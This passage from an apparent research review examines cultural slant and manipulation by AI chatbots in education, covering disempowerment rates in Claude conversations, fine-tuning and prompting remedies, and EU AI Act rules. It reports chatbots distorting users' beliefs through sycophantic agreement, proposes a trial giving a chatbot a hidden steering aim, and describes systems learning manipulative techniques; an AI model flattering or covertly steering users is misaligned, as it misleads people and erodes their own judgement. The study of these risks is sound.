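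The trial doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect, because participants also got extra hours of English and a teacher's attention, while the comparison group got neither. The climate study shows that a large share of a gain can come from the lesson around the AI. The trial also didn't examine whose perspectives Copilot's texts presented. Still, its result is serious evidence that slant isn't the only thing that matters, since better English lets a student read more books, newspapers and websites, including some that contradict the chatbot.

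But access doesn't guarantee gains. Students in Turkey, also a middle-income country, learned less with an unrestricted chatbot than without one. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* finds, however, that AI-supported mentoring can help socioeconomically disadvantaged students manage their own learning when the rules forbid the AI from supplying answers.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

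People in trials and interviews know they are being studied. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60% used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Software read and classified the conversations so the researchers did not have to see private messages.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mainly rated the potential for each problem as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that a problem had occurred, such as a user returning to express regret.

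| Problem | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted view of reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

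The last column covers conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so it is not a share of the column before it. The true rates could be higher, because people may never notice a distortion or may not tell the chatbot about it.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. Distorted views of reality usually came from sycophantic agreement and rarely from outright invention. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, including those in which they seem to have adopted a false belief.

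A student's risk grows with the number of conversations they have. If every conversation carried the same 0.076% risk, a student who had ten a week for forty weeks would have about a 26% chance of at least one with severe potential to distort their view of reality. But the risk is concentrated in personal topics and among people in distress, so the chance is probably far lower for a typical student doing homework and much higher for a few students.

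The classifier's accuracy is also less reassuring than it sounds. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Small errors also matter more when the problem is rare. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations in 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe (an invented rate), about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and outsiders can't check the conversations.

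For research on learners, the study is mainly useful for identifying which conversations to examine. It gives no separate rate for students, and it probably included few school pupils because Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults. The 5% rate for society and culture suggests that conversations about politics or religion deserve more attention than those about programming. Careers were also among the most common subjects on which people handed over decisions, behind personal relationships but ahead of academic work.

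The definition also excludes much of what worries teachers, because it concerns what happens to a person in a given situation, while learner autonomy is an ability. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. A student who lets Claude do every algebra exercise could fail the exam and still not be counted in their figures.

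An unnoticed cultural slant would probably not appear in the rates either. The scheme treats biased information as a moderate problem, but another Claude model classified the conversations. If neither model detects that Popov is missing from an account of early radio, the conversation will count as accurate. The low rates are therefore reassuring about delusions and extreme dependence, but provide very little evidence about culture-bound answers.

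### Culture, manipulation and learning in one trial

None of these trials measured cultural perspective, manipulation and learning together. The Turkish and Nigerian trials tested what students learned but not whose perspective they absorbed. The climate study scored how well students considered other people's interests, but didn't check whether the AI favoured some of those people. Shu, Karell and colleagues came closest, because their work on protest summaries covers both recall and opinion. However, they studied adults for only one session, and no version had a hidden aim.

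In a combined trial, researchers might randomly assign classes to study a history unit with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that always includes rival national accounts, or a textbook. Afterwards, with the chatbots switched off, students would answer factual questions, give their own opinions, and list the accounts they knew and where they would look for others. To test manipulation ethically, researchers could give another version of the chatbot a harmless hidden aim, such as steering students towards one of two equally good essay topics. They would explain this to the students at the end and test everyone again some months later.

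Such a trial would need about 800 students in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift in opinion as small as the one from GPT-4o's default summaries (0.14 standard deviations). Assigning whole classes instead of individual students could easily triple that number. This may be one reason researchers have studied learning and slant separately, although a school system that already gives every pupil a chatbot would have enough classes to study both together.

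## Trials of remedies

A remedy for slant can act on the model, the answer, the student or the school. Remedies that act on the model are the easiest to test, because researchers can ask it the same questions before and after a change. Testing whether a remedy leaves students better able to judge for themselves is harder.

### Naming a country

The easiest remedy to apply is cultural prompting, which means naming the learner's country in the prompt. It works fairly well on value surveys. In Tao and colleagues' audit, it usually moved the newer OpenAI models closer to national values, and it cut the average error of the four 2026 models that Daryani and colleagues tested by more than half. A small gain for one model may still be noise, since changing the prompt's tone can also shift the model's answers.

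Naming a country may change answers that the student wanted left alone. A student who writes "I am Nigerian" to get the right inheritance law might also get a narrower list of degrees, as Shailya and colleagues' imaginary applicants did.

Personal details are also a weak guide to one person's views. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, cite an analysis by Hu and Collier in which details such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. They also cite Meister and colleagues, who found that models described a group more accurately when they estimated what percentage would choose each option than when they answered repeatedly as one of its members. Asking a model how Jordanians disagree about an issue is therefore probably better than asking it to answer as a Jordanian.

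### Retraining on survey answers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele reported an attempt to correct two small models this way: Bielik, from Poland, and Qwen3-4B, from China's Alibaba. They gave each model 63 profiles that specified a person's country, sex, age group and education, and asked 100 times per profile how important God was to that person, from 1 to 10. In the World Values Survey, Americans averaged 6.7, Slovaks 6.4 and Chinese respondents 2.8. (Slovakia stood in for Poland, which is missing from that round of the survey.)

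They compared the whole spread of answers, not only the averages. If P(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and Q(k) is the same share of the model's answers, then:

error = (1/9) × Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

The error ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the largest possible mismatch. Suppose half of a group answers 1, the other half answers 10, and the model always answers 5. The model's average is close to the group's, but the error is 0.5 because P(k) is always 0.5 while Q(k) is either 0 or 1.

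For each model, Czolgowski and Iyasele chose five profiles with especially large errors, all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They then trained the model on those groups' answers to about 200 other survey questions, none about religion. The table gives the average error for each country. The "after" column adds the published changes to the original errors.

| Model | Profiles | Error before | Error after |
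|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | American | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Bielik | Slovak | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Bielik | Chinese | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Qwen | American | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Qwen | Slovak | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Qwen | Chinese | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Bielik's error on its five target profiles fell by 16.8%, from 0.34 to 0.28, but its error on Chinese profiles rose by 50.2% on average, and 20 of the 23 got worse. Its five worst profiles were all American before the training and all Chinese people aged 50 or over afterwards. The trained model gave higher numbers for almost every profile, which brought its answers closer to those of Americans and Slovaks but further from those of the more secular Chinese. A developer who checked only the average for the 58 other profiles would have found no significant change, because the improvement for Slovak profiles partly offset the larger errors for Chinese ones.

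Qwen got worse even on the groups it was supposed to learn about, with an average rise of 13.9%. It is the smaller model and started further from the survey, but the experiment can't show whether either fact explains the failure. The experiment also covers only one question and three countries, so the sizes of these changes may differ elsewhere.

The method could also replace a foreign slant with a national stereotype. The training examples contained only each group's most common answer, so the model learned nothing from people who answered differently. The error measure hardly penalizes this when a country's opinions are lopsided. For example, 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1. A model that gave that answer for every Chinese person would be wrong by an average of 1.8 points, an error of 1.8/9, or 0.20. This is lower than Bielik's error after training, even though it ignores the views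 of nearly half the respondents.

### Asking for the disagreement

Changing a model's instructions doesn't alter the model itself, so it can't harm answers to other users. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) tested this approach on the Night Attack at Târgoviște in 1462, when Vlad the Impaler of Wallachia, now part of Romania, raided the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. The researchers extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles, matched those that conflicted, and had a model summarise them under four sets of instructions. An LLM then scored each summary from 0 to 1 for neutrality, which the paper defines as reporting the dispute and attributing each claim without taking a side.

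When the model was told only to summarise the sources, its summaries scored 0.47 because it often chose one side's version. The score rose to 1.00 when it was told to preserve the conflict, attribute each claim and leave the dispute unresolved. Asking the model to write as an academic historian or a diplomatic mediator worked almost as well (0.97 and 0.95), so the exact wording may not matter much.

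Suppose a student asks whether the Night Attack succeeded. The wording of both answers below is invented, but the rival claims are examples from the paper. An answer with a single account might be:

> Yes. Vlad's surprise attack was a heroic victory and caused 15,000 Ottoman casualties.

An answer with attributed rival accounts might be:

> It depends on what Vlad was trying to do. A Romanian account calls the attack a victory and claims 15,000 Ottoman casualties. A Turkish account calls it a failed assassination, because the sultan survived, and emphasizes Vlad's cruelty more.

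The longer answer gives the student two claims to look up and shows that the dispute is partly about Vlad's aim. It would be even better if it named the historians, since "a Turkish account" may suggest that all Turks agree.

The instruction asked for almost exactly what the judge was scoring, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The test covered one event and had no human readers, so it can't show whether students would remember or use the rival account. The method may also miss omissions, because when one article leaves out a fact, it has no opposing claim to compare. Creanga and colleagues found such an omission in Russian Wikipedia's coverage of the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia, which barely mentioned deportations in the versions they checked from 2005 to 2020.

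### Labels, lessons and first judgements

Labels and warnings seem to affect people's knowledge more than their behavior. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books, a warning and a "Sponsored" label roughly doubled people's accuracy at identifying promoted books but did not clearly reduce how many people chose one. Warnings about sycophantic chatbots and biased writing suggestions also did not remove their influence. Disclosing only that an AI wrote a text gives readers even less information, and in Karell and colleagues' work it made no significant difference to what readers remembered.

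A more specific label, such as "This answer leaves out the Russian claim," might work better. But a system that could detect the missing claim could include it instead.

AI-literacy lessons try to prepare students in advance. The Star's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026) reports that for many schools this means helping children see chatbots' flaws. Such awareness is a reasonable start but may achieve little by itself. Koyuturk and colleagues' training on sycophancy reduced one kind of copied mistake in the chatbot's advice but did not detectably improve people's final decisions. Practice at checking may matter more than awareness, although in Gousopoulos's climate lessons checking was only correlated with improvement.

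Another approach is to have students commit to a judgement before they see the chatbot's answer, so that they can compare the two and a teacher can see what changed. Koyuturk and colleagues, Batista and Griffiths, and Conlon and Schwardmann all asked people for a first judgement. But everyone who used a chatbot in these experiments gave a first judgement, so the results can't show whether committing first helps.

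The mistakes in people's first rankings tended to reappear in GPT-4o's advice, so a student who pastes a first judgement into the chat may get the same judgement back with better arguments. Students would be safer keeping it on paper until the chatbot has answered. Committing to a first judgement might also make them more stubborn, which would protect them from wrong advice but make them less likely to accept correct advice.

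The clearest changes in behaviour came from tools that changed what students had to do. In the Turkish mathematics trial, a tutor that gave hints instead of answers prevented most of the harm to later test results. The climate assistant refused to make the decision, and students who used it wrote better analyses on their own afterwards. Neither trial measured slant, but a history tutor could similarly ask a pupil to look for the missing account before the tutor supplies it.

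### Local models, teachers and second sources

Czolgowski and Iyasele's results before fine-tuning give school systems little reason to prefer a model built in their own country. Qwen's largest error was for Chinese people, and Bielik matched Slovaks better than Americans but matched Chinese people best. Google's Gemma 3, the American model in the comparison, had a larger error for Americans (0.29) than for Chinese people (0.20). The Gemma errors may be unreliable, because Czolgowski and Iyasele also report that the model answered 7 for nearly everyone, which would give an error of about 0.47 for Chinese profiles, not 0.20.

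Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect, but did not test, that raters in preference training consider a moderately religious answer safer than a very secular one, which would explain Qwen's result. A local model may still be better at the local language, law and school syllabus. It may also be more partisan, like the Korean model whose answers usually took Korea's side in Kim and Kim's audit.

Teachers can supply what a chatbot leaves out, but this takes time, and teachers have perspectives of their own. In the climate study, one group did the investigation with a teacher and no AI, and the investigation itself accounted for more of the gain than the AI did. This is good evidence for well-planned lessons, but it doesn't show how often teachers notice a slant.

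Consulting several sources helps only if they differ, and several chatbots may share the same slant. Wikipedia's language editions, however, can be surprisingly independent of one another. Creanga and colleagues examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. Only two sources appeared in more than one edition, partly because editors cite work in languages they can read.

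In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported a pro-Romanian account, so a student who judged the article by its long reference list might mistake one side's view for a consensus. The Hungarian article was much more balanced, with 23% pro-Romanian and 25% pro-Hungarian citations. The English one had 32% pro-Romanian citations and no pro-Hungarian ones, so English articles are not automatically neutral. A teacher could give half the class a translation of the Romanian article and the other half the Hungarian one, then have them compare notes. This would take most of a lesson, but few students are likely to compare the articles on their own, since most people in Melumad and Yun's research did not click on a source link.

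### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act bans harmful manipulation by AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and most of the Act's other rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, and the ban applies only if all of them hold:

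1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour substantially, by making them much less able to reach an informed decision.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they exploit weaknesses in preference training. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist. It is therefore broader than philosophical accounts that require manipulation to be intended or hidden.

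Even so, an ordinary unintended slant would almost certainly not trigger it. GPT-4o's default summaries of the two protests moved readers' opinions slightly, which is far from a substantial distortion of behaviour. A changed view of strikes is also not the serious physical, psychological or financial harm that the guidelines describe. The guidelines exclude "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. They are stricter about false information from systems used in sensitive areas, including education, but only where serious harm is likely.

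The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age, disability or poverty. Under the guidelines, a system that disadvantages poorer people because of biased training data does not automatically break this rule, but it can if the provider knows that the system discriminates unlawfully, can expect significant harm and does nothing. A tutor that gives low-income students slightly simpler explanations would probably not break the rule.

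A tutor that deceived a student into taking on heavy debt for a worthless course could well fall under the manipulation ban. EU consumer law may be more useful in milder cases, because it does not require significant harm and, according to the guidelines, even accurate information can mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their decision. But it deals with commercial practices, so it would not help a pupil who got a one-sided account of a war.

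*Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that authorities had announced no enforcement action about a year after the bans took effect.

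The EU's AI Act already bans emotion recognition in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, lists as high-risk the systems that may determine access to education or the course of someone's career, such as software that scores exams. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in education.

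The high-risk rules would probably apply from December 2027 if a school used a model to mark exams, but probably not if a chatbot used the same model to explain the history of radio. The chatbot's provider must still make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI, but this does not show them whose perspective the answer reflects.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, first published guidance on generative AI in education and research in 2023. The guidance recommends a minimum age of 13 for using these tools in the classroom and warns that they can further marginalise minority voices. UNESCO has also produced AI competency frameworks for teachers and students. The guidance clearly covers unintended cultural slant, but UNESCO only offers advice, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty from the agency.

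### Conflicts between remedies

Adapting answers to a learner's culture can exclude the views the learner is least likely to hear elsewhere. A student in Jordan who asks how families divide an inheritance needs to know Jordanian law, and may understand it better with local examples. But if the chatbot also gives only arguments that most Jordanians accept, a student who is unsure about the tradition gets little help in judging it. Brighouse argued for teaching children about ways of life other than their parents' for the same reason.

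A fixed foreign default is no better, because students may never see their own tradition explained well. A sensible compromise is to adapt the language, examples, legal facts and syllabus while keeping the range of positions the same. Someone still has to decide which positions to include and in what order.

Another option is to let students choose a model's perspective. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, which has eleven versions trained to reflect different groups, and users select the one they want. This makes the slant visible, but each version may be a stereotype, and students may pick only the ones they already agree with.

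Showing every view has a different drawback, since it can make a baseless claim look respectable. Suppose a pupil asks whether Romania's wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for crimes of the Holocaust. A chatbot told to present conflicting views without resolving them might treat denial and the documentary record as equally credible. Ortu and colleagues found that models sometimes treat factual and distorted accounts as equally sound even without such an instruction.

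Creanga and colleagues recognise this danger. They distinguish disagreements about interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, from factual contradictions, such as the number of casualties. If one source says 1,500 and another says 15,000, a chatbot can report both figures but should not average them. It should say where each comes from and which has better support.

Somebody has to judge which claim has better support, and a government that censors history would call its critics' account baseless. A chatbot should therefore give the evidence along with the verdict, for example by naming the census or army records behind a figure. An older student could check some of that evidence, but a 13-year-old would probably need a teacher's help.
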